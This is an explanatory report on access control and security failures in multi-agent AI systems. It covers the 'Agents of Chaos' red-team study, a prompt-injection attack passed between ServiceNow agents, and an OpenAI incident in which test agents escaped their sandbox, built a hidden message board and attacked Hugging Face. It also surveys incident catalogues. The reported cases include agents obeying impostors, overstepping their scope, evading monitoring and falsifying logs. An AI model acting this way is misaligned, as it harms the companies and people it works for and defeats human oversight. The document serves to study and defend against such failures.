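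R(a, u) = P(u) ∩ R(a)

Under this rule, an employee who may use five of the thirty systems can reach at most those five, however many agents pass the request along. The rule protects least when the requester has the most access, because an administrator who may use all thirty systems can still reach them all.

A stricter version narrows the rights at every step. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) limits an agent's authority to the permissions shared by every link in the chain. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the same idea to systems, types of action and types of data, and merges any lists of forbidden combinations. If an employee with access to five systems delegates read-only access, and the first agent passes on access to two of them, the next agent can only read those two. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a proof that no agent in such a chain can gain authority beyond the original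 grant. The proof assumes that every step only narrows the grant and that something checks the credential at every step.

Strict narrowing would cause trouble in the ten-agent company. If the first agent has permissions for systems 1 to 3 and the second for systems 4 to 6, they have no permissions in common, so the second agent can do nothing for the first. Yet the first agent probably asked for help because it needed systems 4 to 6. It must either be able to pass on the employee's rights to use systems that it can't use itself, or hold very broad rights of its own.

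Muruaga points out that existing token standards can list every party that handled a request, but the last agent's authority stays as broad as the first's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the resulting action as "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization". In its example, an agent asked to summarise documents inherits the right to edit them. AGNTCY has sketched a credential for A2A that would name the original user, each agent in the chain, the task and the one action allowed, but it doesn't issue it yet.

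Some problems would remain even if every request carried the right credential and nobody attacked the system. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes one agent combining data that two others retrieved. The user may not be allowed to see the combination, as in Stripe's case of the two unrelated customers. Access rights can also change during a long job. If an employee loses access to a project at noon, a report that an agent finishes at three may still contain project data the agent copied that morning.

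### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public test of these failures. The researchers ran six agents on OpenClaw, each on its own isolated virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, Discord access, their own files and a shell, which lets a program run almost any command on its machine. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes 11 case studies and five others in which the experiment mostly didn't go as the researchers had expected.

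The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own instructions, so the set-up was looser than a careful company would allow. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that certain failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Stronger models have come out since. Communication between agents is central to only four of the 11 cases, although people cite the study as evidence about groups of agents. In most of the other seven cases, a person manipulates a single agent.

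Kodathala later sorted the cases by cause and counted seven of the 11 as failures of identity or authorisation. Two more involved exhausted resources, and two had nothing to do with authorisation. Kodathala built a tool that checks who is behind each agent action, and so has a reason to see the problem this way. Still, the count fits the case descriptions well. Agents repeatedly did what they were asked without a reliable way to tell whether the person asking had any right to it.

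### Obeying the wrong person

Each agent in the study had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled it. Two agents, Mira and Doug, carried out most requests from people other than their owners, including running commands, listing files and transferring data. A researcher told another agent, Ash, that a deadline was close, and got a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. The agent Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the email's contents.

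People made all of these requests, but the agents were responding to text that another agent could also have sent. An agent inside a company may have more reason to comply, since requests from colleagues' agents are a normal part of its work.

Impersonation adds to the risk. One researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher, the agent compared the account IDs and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no history there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

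The account ID differed from the owner's in both channels, so the information Ash needed was available each time. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but less with an agent that also receives email, A2A requests and support tickets, because each of these identifies people differently. Messages with a verified signature are a more general remedy.

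### Passing instructions to a more powerful agent

An attacker who can't reach a powerful agent directly may be able to reach it through a weaker one that sends it messages. The security company AppOmni demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle IT problems and other staff requests. ServiceNow agents deployed to the same chat assistant join one team by default and can find and pass work to one another.

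AppOmni's researcher created a ServiceNow user who could open support tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to put instructions in a ticket. When an administrator later had a harmless agent process the ticket, that agent called on a more capable one, which copied text from a restricted ticket into one the low-privileged user could read. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role or emailed data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

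The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the job. Passing the requester's rights along with the request did not stop the attack, because the platform treated the administrator as the requester while the instructions came from the author of the ticket. This is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. A company that adopts the formula R(a, u) therefore has to be sure that u is the person whose instructions the agent is following.

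ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, according to The Hacker News (2025). This reply has some merit, because administrators can control who may discover an agent, split agents into separate teams and make powerful actions wait for a person's approval. But AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, found that users often don't realise the platform has grouped their agents, so they are unlikely to change the setting. The demonstration was a staged test, so MIT's AI Agent Index lists it as risk research and not as an incident.

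*Agents of Chaos* describes a slower version of the same attack. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When reminded of the date, Ash read the document and sent the agent Flux a manipulative email. Without being told to, Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the constitution, which gave the researcher a possible route to another agent.

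Cruder attempts failed. When another researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast malicious instructions, the agent decoded the hidden text, recognized its purpose and refused. It also ignored instructions inside an image and more than a dozen variations on fake administrator commands. The constitution may have worked because the agent had helped to write it and the dangerous parts came later.

### Repeating an error as fact

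False information can spread between agents without an attacker. In the first case study, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email software, with the researcher's approval. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox. Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an agent from outside the study that had only read about it put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. There had been no theft, because the researcher had volunteered the password and asked for the deletion.

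In another case, a researcher posing as Ash's owner lied to the agent, saying that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Within minutes, people in the lab were asking about an urgent email from Ash. The alarming claim came from an agent they knew, and nothing showed them that it rested on one unverified message.

Agreement between agents can make a weak claim look stronger. Doug and Mira each received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly judged the email to be a trick, and each treated the other's verdict as support. But both had checked by asking the Discord account that the email said was compromised. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same reassuring answer, so the second agent's verdict added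 little assurance. The agents also ran on the same model, which made them more likely to make the same mistake.

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes how the consequences of an error grow as agents gain autonomy. A mistake by a model alone produces a false statement. If the model has tools, the same mistake can become a wrong action, and if it is connected to other agents, the false statement can spread to all of them. In Meta's forum incident, a false statement led to a wrong action, which a person carried out. If a second agent had read the forum post and acted on it, the exposure wouldn't have required a person.

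### Conversations without an end

Shapira and colleagues also tried to trap agents in loops. They got the idea from a false alarm. Two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The deliberate attempts had mixed results. In one, Ash sensibly stopped watching its files for changes after about three minutes. In another, Ash was asked to update a file and monitor it at the same time. It started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the set-up was complete. In a third, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash correctly explained the confusion but did nothing about it, and Flux identified the mistake after about six minutes.

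The fourth attempt produced a lasting conversation. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, or very roughly 45,000 words. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a skill. Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

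That much text costs little, so anyone checking only the bill might have missed it. The bigger concern is that the agents moved on to work nobody had requested and left a permanent process on their owner's server. In a company with thousands of agents, few people would have time to read such a long conversation, and the resulting skill could affect later work by agents that took no part in the conversation.

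### The case for letting agents talk

The same channels also make agents more useful. One agent, Doug, had learned how to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked it. The two agents compared their set-ups, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. Otherwise, a person would have had to diagnose the difference between the two machines.

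Messages can also spread caution. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied, but Doug refused. When the agents later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests and asked their owner for guidance. The owner had only reminded the agents to check their email. A company that banned all messages between agents would lose warnings like this one.

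Whether several agents do a job better than one depends on the job. Kahn (2025), in *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*, describes 180 controlled experiments at Google with models from three companies. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts at the same time, a team with a coordinator performed 80% better than a single agent. On tasks whose steps had to be done in order, teams of every kind did 39% to 70% worse. The researchers attributed this to the agents having a fixed number of tokens, which several agents quickly used up working out how to use tools.

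For sequential tasks, they recommended a single agent whenever it could succeed at least 45% of the time. Models have improved considerably since those experiments, so a single agent should now reach that threshold on more tasks, and the case for using a team on sequential work has probably weakened.

The financial tests also suggest that agents don't need to talk very much, because most of the benefit came from dividing the work. A team with no coordinator, in which each agent did its own part, beat a single agent by 57%. A team with a coordinator beat a single agent by 80%, which is only about 15% better than the team without one.

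The coordinator arrangement can also limit what agents reach. If the other nine agents in the ten-agent company can answer the coordinator but can't make requests, each still has access to only three systems. But the coordinator can reach all thirty and reads every answer, so an instruction planted in any answer would go straight to the agent most able to carry it out.

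## What happened when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI found a shared channel?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI turned a shared internal service into a message board. Agents can usually message each other because somebody has connected them, but OpenAI staff had meant each of these agents to work alone. They were among tens of thousands that staff had started on a security test. About 700 of the 1,200 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the intrusion, and OpenAI discovered its own part in it a week after it ended.

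### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent is given a description of a software flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs the test to measure how well a model can hack before deciding on safeguards, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

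Many of the tasks have no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the flaw described, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside team's report on the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

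About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet or to other agents. But agents doing technical work often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package repository, a store of software components. Many agents used the same credential to access it.

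### From a missing file to an intrusion

The messages began two months before the intrusion, during training. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the repository asking for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the repository. Around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
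| June 26 | Agents obtain administrator rights over the repository |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity takes the repository down. Responders find that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuild it |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
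| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them on the board |
| July 11–13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data and source code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown party |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the test |
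| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and then the public |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

On July 17, after the announcement but before the discovery, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data.

The first message on the new board was a request for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, the total was more than 70,000 messages and files. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but agents soon organised joint projects with dozens or hundreds of participants. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work from this coordinator, sometimes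 through other agents.

Sharing discoveries had much the same effect as sharing permissions. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and from then on every agent on the board could use them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. That rate may not hold for agents in general, because these 533 had already found the board and stayed on it, while most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used it.

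Agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. One hesitated because its task didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* made the same mistake when they obeyed people who weren't their owners. Some of OpenAI's agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". But only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

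The published accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of meeting, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check how an agent had obtained its flag. METR's account is better supported because it draws on the agents' recorded reasoning, and OpenAI's own blog post describes the same concern about the scorer. OpenAI's copy of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

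### Which boundaries failed

The access checks at Amazon and Meta worked as designed, whereas agents at OpenAI broke into systems. However, they didn't need to break into anything to start communicating. OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other, but they all had access to the same package repository, which wasn't built to keep its users' activity separate. Permission to install packages was therefore enough for an agent to leave text where others would see it.

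Agents used the shared credential as a starting point for gaining administrator rights. After the outage, OpenAI removed the credential from new work and blocked the route the agents had used. The rebuild also erased the old message board as a side effect. But the new repository still let agents leave text for others, and they had a new board running a day after the tests resumed.

The restriction on internet access had a similar gap. OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one agent's attempt to connect directly. But the repository could contact outside sites because it had to fetch packages, and agents found ways to make it send requests for them. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, in which ordinary software used its network access on behalf of programs that had none.

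An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, and responders saw it again on June 27. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. If they had known, they might have treated the outage as a problem with the agents as well as the repository, and kept the tests switched off for longer.

No OpenAI alert identified the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The company already had monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, so judging them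 on the same incident favours them.

Text in a shared service can also remain available after the agents that wrote it stop running. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier attacks still in the repository and used it to regain administrator access.

### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone knew where the attack came from. The disclosure described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

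OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had run commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

Hugging Face detected the attack partly with AI and then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first wouldn't process the attack records because their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. It also closed the flaws that had let the attackers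 in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI removed the package repository from the research environment involved. High-risk work must now run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, so compromising one service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. These changes address the July failure more directly than a better repository would, since agents had broken into the rebuilt one within a week.

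OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also writing clearer rules about who must be told about a problem and who can stop a run. This part of the plan is the most directly relevant to the warnings missed in May and June.

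OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It is expanding training that rewards them for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. When OpenAI published these plans on August 26, some of the work was unfinished and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The same documents describe automatic shutdown of dangerous runs as a goal, so in severe cases OpenAI still relied on a person to respond to an alert.

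### Six days on site

METR evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems safe. At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the raw reasoning, and could question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

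OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, almost all about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated or whether its fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note in the text.

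METR therefore provides good outside evidence about the agents' behaviour, but very little about the failures of permissions and alerting, for which the public depends largely on OpenAI. OpenAI's account is more believable because it includes several embarrassing details, such as the decision on June 27 to let the test continue, but it still leaves things out. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR says the instructions clearly restricted each agent to the flaw named in its task, but outsiders can't check the wording.

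METR's independence is open to question because it would like to investigate the next incident too, and OpenAI decides whether it can. OpenAI also gets credit for inviting outside scrutiny while controlling what the outsiders may examine. METR partly acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that it worried about discouraging companies from calling in outside researchers and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions on the questions it was asked and says OpenAI was forthcoming with data. METR also took no payment, and its disagreement with OpenAI over the agents' motive suggests that it didn't just repeat the company's account. But neither point makes up for the questions that OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out.

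Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on AI agents, using about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this could weaken their findings. Their AI analysts missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of deliberate deception by the analysts but couldn't rule it out. The transcripts were also imperfect, since agents had falsified small parts of about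 7% of them. These problems probably don't affect the main counts much, but individual anecdotes about what an agent "thought" deserve more caution.

### Rebuilding the first step

The investigators could describe what the agents did, but they couldn't rerun events with one thing changed. Wang, Alam and colleagues tried this on a small scale in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). They put 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in separate containers on an offline network. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which a note said had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it.

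All 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, and 11 posted a request for a key. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. In an otherwise identical control, the same line of the file listed a read-only mirror instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

A separate run of 100 agents added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. This shows that a written rule can fail badly at keeping agents apart. The 78% who posted is far more than the earlier 31%, but the difference doesn't show that the rule encouraged them, because the run's instructions also included a sentence about scoring that the reports on the OpenAI incident don't mention. That sentence may have increased the pressure to find a key, although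 in four rebuilds that contained an added sentence about scoring or a deadline, harm was about as common after the researchers removed it.

Much of what happened at OpenAI didn't happen in the rebuild. No agent shared a key, because none of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs opened the board. The experiment therefore shows agents asking for help, but not cooperating, taking assignments or joining an attack. Wang and colleagues didn't try to recreate the sandbox escape, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test can't reproduce.

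The rebuild also made the first step easier than it had been in July, because its configuration file pointed agents to a message board. OpenAI's agents had to make one out of a service meant for installing software. When the file didn't mention the board, the Haiku agents didn't use it. Leaving a channel out of an agent's instructions may be enough to stop a small model from using it, but OpenAI's experience suggests that more capable models will look for channels nobody has told them about.

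### How much applies to office agents

OpenAI's agents had little in common with a company agent that summarises expense reports. Their hacking test required them to attack software, and they had unusually large reasoning budgets and no cybersecurity filters. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. When OpenAI later ran the ExploitGym hacking test with the instructions and surrounding code from its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

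That is a large reduction, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they measured attacks on infrastructure rather than messages on an unapproved channel. A low attack rate per agent also offers less protection when agents share what they find, as they did with the Hugging Face credentials.

Kahn (2026) argues that the incident should make every company rethink how it secures its agents. The argument is strongest for the early steps of the incident. Office agents rarely have a reason to break into another company, but they often get tasks they can't finish because a file has moved or a permission has expired. They also share ticket systems, document stores and code repositories, where one agent can leave text that another will read. Many companies deliberately give their agents message channels and internet access, so the agents wouldn't need to get around any isolation before cooperating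 on something nobody had asked for.

The tendency to communicate may also come from a skill that companies want. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and believes that some models extended this skill to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. Such cases were rare in training, but the serious ones became more common as training went on.

The earliest warning signs in OpenAI's record came from tasks much more like office work than hacking. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them without internet access, so it tried to get online through the package repository. Four days later, an agent on a similar task needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

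## What do incident records show about how these agents fail?

The agent's note about the protein file is public only because OpenAI investigated a much larger incident and published what it found. Most internal failures never get that kind of attention. To learn how agents usually fail, outsiders have to rely on news stories, company reports, researchers' demonstrations and catalogues compiled from them. The catalogues now hold several hundred cases, from which outsiders can learn a fair amount about coding agents that delete things, but much less about agents that handle a company's files and messages.

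### How an event gets into a record

The AI Incident Database groups public reports of the same event into one numbered incident, and anyone can submit a report. One report, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), is a copy of a blog post about the Amazon outage. The blogger states as fact that Kiro acted without asking permission, which outsiders can't verify. The database's editors more carefully describe Kiro as "reportedly implicated" in their own title.

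The OECD runs a monitor that builds entries from clusters of news articles, with AI writing the summaries and the explanations of why each story counts. The explanation in the entry on the Meta exposure mixes in other cases from the same article, including agents that attacked company systems. Another entry, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), summarises an industry report on how many organisations had suffered breaches. According to the entry's own explanation, the article describes no specific incident.

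Other catalogues draw on the same material. Staff at the AIAAIC repository select incidents and controversies by hand from public sources, while a tracker at MIT adds new labels to the AI Incident Database's records. An event that appears in three catalogues may therefore have only one news story as its source.

None of these catalogues requires its editors to record how an agent came to do damage. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to record this in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, which left 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source. Their employer sells security products for agents, but they disclose this interest and are unusually frank about what the registry can't show.

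In 285 of the 487 records, somebody reported a weakness to a vendor or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those 285 involved actual harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action. A large campaign counts as one record, so the leak of screenshots from over 300 organisations would count only once.

Companies' own reports are the most detailed source, but they mostly describe testing. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, looked for incidents in which an agent exceeded its scope, limiting the search to those with a published account from a developer, evaluator or government body. Of the 22 incidents that qualified, 21 took place in evaluations, training or internal tests. In the only one from ordinary use, a coding agent deleted a live database in July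 2025.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a similar bias. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it excludes accidental errors. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, 21 came from reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, and companies privately shared only two.

### What 199 incidents have in common

Wang and colleagues published the most useful catalogue for this subject in November 2026. They looked for events first reported since January 2025 in which an agent used a tool and either caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Six rounds of web searches by AI agents produced 253 reports. Other agents then compared each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own investigation.

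Nearly a third of the reports needed changes. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of them, usually by fixing a number, a date or the name of a model. They couldn't confirm another seven, and two more contradicted their sources. According to the headline of one of these two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and found human error.

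Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for further study because an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm and the incident could be reproduced without training a model. There were 63 eligible incidents in 2025, and 136 between January and October 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59.

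Two AI models assigned each incident a root cause, and a third chose the cause when they disagreed. The table shows how many incidents had each cause and how many of those caused harm "in the wild", meaning outside a test or demonstration. The last two examples are hypothetical.

| Root cause | What the agent does | Example | All 199 | 72 in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acts on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount | Claude Code removes the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online data community | 25 | 23 |
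| Unchecked authority | Takes a drastic step that would normally need a person's approval or a limit | Coding agents publish internal screenshots | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Leaves its assigned scope to reach its goal | An agent escapes from a sandbox during a test | 27 | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Breaks an explicit rule from its user | An agent changes a system during a code freeze, when changes are forbidden | 8 | 7 |
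| Untrusted instruction | Follows instructions planted in something it reads | An email makes an office assistant send out private data | 82 | 2 |
| Untrusted component | Uses a tool that is malicious, or that somebody altered after approval | An email tool adds a hidden recipient to every message | 21 | – |
| Fabrication | States something false that somebody relies on | A support bot invents a login policy and customers cancel | 6 | – |
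| Failure escalation | Turns an error into something worse while trying to fix it | An agent wipes a server after an update fails | 2 | – |
| Manipulation | Gives in to persuasion during a conversation | Somebody talks a payments agent into a transfer | 1 | – |

Wang and colleagues don't give separate figures for the four rarest causes of real-world incidents, but those four causes together account for the remaining nine incidents.

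Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. The agent was usually doing its job when it deleted the wrong thing or took a drastic step that nobody had to approve. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products used prompt injection. A company that tests its agents only against prompt injection would miss most of the failures that caused harm.

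Part of this contrast comes from how people find incidents. Researchers who demonstrate attacks naturally produce cases with an attacker. Real attackers have no reason to publish, and their victims may never notice a theft because the copied files are still there. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents, while agents disclosed data in ten and broke out of a restricted environment in ten. Deletions may really be three times as common as disclosures, but owners are also far more likely to notice missing data than copied data.

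The share of incidents without an attacker also depends on the catalogue. The registry by Kumar and colleagues has 81 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action and did real harm. Of those, 34 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from different rules about what to count. Wang and colleagues count ten attack campaigns separately and leave out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, whereas the registry includes misuse. Both catalogues show that agents often do harm without an attacker, but neither establishes that such cases are the overwhelming majority.

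The catalogues also treat bad advice differently. Wang and colleagues require the agent's own action to have caused the harm, so Meta's forum incident, in which an employee made the damaging change, is a borderline case. Kumar and colleagues record bad advice under a separate heading and found 36 cases, 31 of which did real harm.

### How firm are the causes?

Naming a single root cause often oversimplifies an incident. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and backups. According to *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a coding agent that was supposed to be working in a test environment ran into a credential problem, then sent a command that deleted the live data in nine seconds. PocketOS needed more than two days to recover, partly from a three-month-old backup.

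The agent acted on the wrong system, made an error worse while trying to get around it, and could delete a company's data without anyone's approval. Wang and colleagues tell their labellers to choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, which here would probably be "wrong target". An engineer looking for the easiest fix might be more interested in why a credential the agent could reach allowed it to delete live data and backups.

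Wang and colleagues tested their labels by having a model classify the 72 incidents in the wild again without seeing the earlier answers. The model agreed with those answers on whether there was an attacker for 66 incidents, but on the root cause for only 55. The definition of "unchecked authority" adds to the uncertainty, because labellers may use it only when no other cause fits. Given this much disagreement, the difference between 23 wrong targets and 21 cases of unchecked authority is too small to be meaningful, but both counts exceed the two prompt injections by far more than labelling errors could explain.

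### The settings closest to internal agents

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, more than any other setting. Planted instructions caused 27 of the 67, and in 21 the agent acted on the wrong target. The catalogue has only 25 wrong-target incidents in total, so these are mainly a problem with coding agents, which often have access to a test system and a live system that look nearly identical. The cases are directly relevant to software companies, which use coding agents constantly, but many of the people who report problems with these agents work alone, without an employer's controls.

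The catalogue has 17 incidents involving enterprise agents, the kind that search a company's documents or handle its support tickets. An untrusted instruction caused 15 of them. This could suggest that attackers are the main danger for enterprise agents and that accidents are mostly a problem for programmers.

At most four of the catalogue's 17 enterprise incidents did harm in the wild. Fifteen of them involved planted instructions, which caused only two incidents in the wild across all settings, and the other two had other causes. The rest are demonstrations, tests or accounts of attack campaigns. Researchers can buy an office assistant and attack it in their own laboratory, as AppOmni did with ServiceNow, but they can't watch a bank's internal agent overwrite a spreadsheet. The finding that most real harm had no attacker therefore comes almost entirely from other settings, and may or may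 not hold for office agents.

Eight of the incidents involved multi-agent systems. Untrusted instructions caused three, goal overreach caused three, and unchecked authority and instruction disregard caused one each. Even if these eight were a random sample, the share of all multi-agent incidents caused by untrusted instructions could be anywhere from about 14% to 69%. They weren't randomly sampled, so the uncertainty is greater.

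These eight documented failures show that agents working together can fail in at least four ways, and a company can test its own system for each. Eight cases are too few to establish which of the four a company should fix first, or whether a team of agents is more dangerous than a single one.

### A security company's count

Halamish and Tokarev, who work at the data security company Cyera, collected 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, including entries from the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. They filtered the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and a manual review, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these (55%), an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

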